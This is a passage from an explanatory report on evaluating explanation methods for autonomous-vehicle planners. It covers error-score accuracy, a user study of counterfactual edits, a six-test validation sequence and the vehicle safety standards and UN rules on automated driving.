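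An AUROC of 0.77 is too low for an alarm in a car. Suppose 1% of plans lead to a collision, and the risk scores of good and bad plans follow normal distributions of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the good plans would then catch about 41% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it would flag about 1,030, and only 41 of those would lead to a collision. Computing the heat maps also takes minutes per scene.

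The score is more useful for choosing which recorded scenes engineers should examine first. Yang and colleagues selected the 10% of unseen cases with the highest predicted error. This selection included 40% to 42% of the cases with the largest distance from the recorded path, about four times as many as a random selection would include.

All of these tests are open-loop, so the planner cannot correct a bad plan half a second later. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certification and recommend independent tests, including closed-loop ones, before using it for operational decisions.

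### Whether explanations help people find a fault

An assessor also has to notice what a correct explanation shows. Zemni and colleagues tested this for OCTET, their method of searching for small edits that flip a decision. They trained a classifier to predict whether a car could turn right, with the deliberate flaw that cars on the left side of the road could also affect its answer.

Two groups of 20 people saw street images with the classifier's decisions. One group also saw a version of each image that OCTET had edited to reverse the decision. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images, without any explanations, and described in their own words how the classifier worked.

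People who had seen the edits predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% in the other group. In the free descriptions, 13 of the 20 people in the first group (65%) used the word "left", which Zemni and colleagues counted as finding the flaw. Nobody in the other group used it. With so few people, the 65% has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance.

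The edits may have helped partly because each one was an extra image with a known decision, so the first group saw twice as many cases. A control group that saw the same number of ordinary images would show how much the explanations themselves contributed.

The study also doesn't measure false alarms. Some people shown OCTET edits for a classifier without the flaw might still write that cars on the left affect it, perhaps because an edit happened to move one. An assessor who reports a fault that doesn't exist could make a manufacturer retrain a sound planner.

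Seven of the 20 people shown the edits still missed the flaw. Zemni and colleagues conclude that automated tests, which only check whether the edits contain the relevant information, can't show that people will notice that information. A safety process could have several assessors examine the same explanations independently. If each had a 65% chance of finding a flaw like this one, three assessors would all miss it about 4% of the time.

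### A sequence of tests

The studies so far suggest six tests for a removal-based explanation, roughly in order of cost. Each can fail for a different reason.

1. **Unedited reruns.** The assessor runs the planner repeatedly on the original scene to measure its noise floor. If the plan moves about as much as it does after real removals, the scores are mostly noise. More sampled paths may solve the problem.
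2. **Empty-patch edits.** The assessor repaints patches of bare road of the same size as the removed objects. If this moves the plan as much as removing the objects did, the scores reflect the editing, and the assessor needs a different way to remove objects.
3. **Repeated seeds.** The assessor repeats the whole explanation with new sampling seeds. If the top object changes, the runs don't identify a main cause. This can happen even after the first two tests succeed, when two objects have similar scores that are both well above the noise.
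4. **Planted shortcuts.** The assessor applies the method to planners with known faults. If it misses them, it isn't faithful, however stable its results are. If it also reports them in planners without the fault, it can't serve as evidence that a fault exists.
5. **Retrained models.** The assessor compares planners that differ only in their training seed. If their explanations differ by more than repeated runs on one planner do, the manufacturer can't reuse an explanation for the next software version.
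6. **Closed-loop checks.** The assessor lets the planner drive in a simulator with and without the object that the explanation names. If the car behaves the same way in both drives, the object affected a single plan but not the driving.

The fourth test is the hardest to set up for a real planner. SpurGen's faults are part of the mock planner's rules, but a trained network may not learn a shortcut that its training data contain. Suppose engineers add a mailbox to most recordings in which the driver brakes. Before testing an explanation, they would have to confirm that the trained planner slows down when a mailbox stands beside an otherwise empty road. If the planner doesn't slow down, an explanation that leaves out the mailbox is correct.

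The planted faults should also include some that another object can hide, such as braking for a mailbox when a pedestrian in the same scene would also make the planner brake. SpurGen probably didn't test this. Every scene contains a road user approaching the car's path, yet mailboxes had the highest average influence of any object, which would be unlikely if the road user alone could produce the same response.

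The number of planted faults limits how much a successful test can show. To be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than 5% of faults, an assessor needs the method to find all of 59 planted faults. Fifty-nine scenes with one faulty planner wouldn't be enough, because they would all test the same fault. Training dozens of faulty planners is realistic only for small models such as PlanT.

The two drives in the closed-loop test soon diverge, so the assessor could repeat each drive with several seeds and record whether the car stops before the crossing or how close it comes to other road users.

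Assessors should fix the thresholds for all six tests before they see the results, so that they cannot adjust them until a favoured explanation passes. Strict thresholds, however, can reject sound explanations. If a sound explanation has a 5% chance of failing each test, and failures are independent, it will fail at least one of the six about 26% of the time. None of the driving studies discussed here runs the whole sequence.

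### What standards and vehicle rules ask for

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It has chapters on assurance arguments, data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. It also covers how to apply ISO 26262, an older standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as sorting risks into four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest.

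The ISO specification is meant to help manufacturers argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that can support such an argument, focusing on machine learning but not detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. None of the clause titles in its main chapters mentions explanations or interpretability, though a clause on, say, safety analysis techniques might still discuss them.

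A tested explanation could be useful under several clauses. One covers the categories of evidence in an assurance argument, and another covers the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. A third covers retraining, renewed validation and renewed approval, when an old explanation may no longer apply.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) gives guidance on explaining AI systems of all kinds and is not specific to vehicles. Its intended readers include policymakers, researchers and people who need an explanation in a suitable format, such as text, images or examples.

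The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the newest rules for automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated driving systems. The rules include a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel UN Regulation 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as covering the approval of vehicles with such systems.

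These rules let the manufacturer choose much of the evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the working group said at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Under the draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, it must contain claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

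According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The summary does not list explanations of a model's decisions, but a manufacturer could still offer them as supporting evidence. The assessor would then have to decide how much weight they deserve.

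How much weight to give an explanation as safety evidence depends on the claim. If the method has done well in the six tests, a removal score can support the claim that a particular version of a planner slows down at crossings because of pedestrians and not only because of the car ahead. It can't support the claim that the planner will always slow down in time, because that claim needs evidence from driving.

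After a crash, an investigator could repeat the explanation only with the records needed to rerun the planner. The draft rules described by Connected Automated Driving require vehicles to store safety-relevant data about the driving system's performance. For a camera-based planner, the investigator would need the camera frames, the car's recent motion and the exact weights. If the planner samples its paths, the investigator would also need the random numbers to reproduce the path it chose. Without them, the investigator could still estimate how the planner tends to respond to a pedestrian in that scene, but not how the pedestrian changed the path the car actually took.
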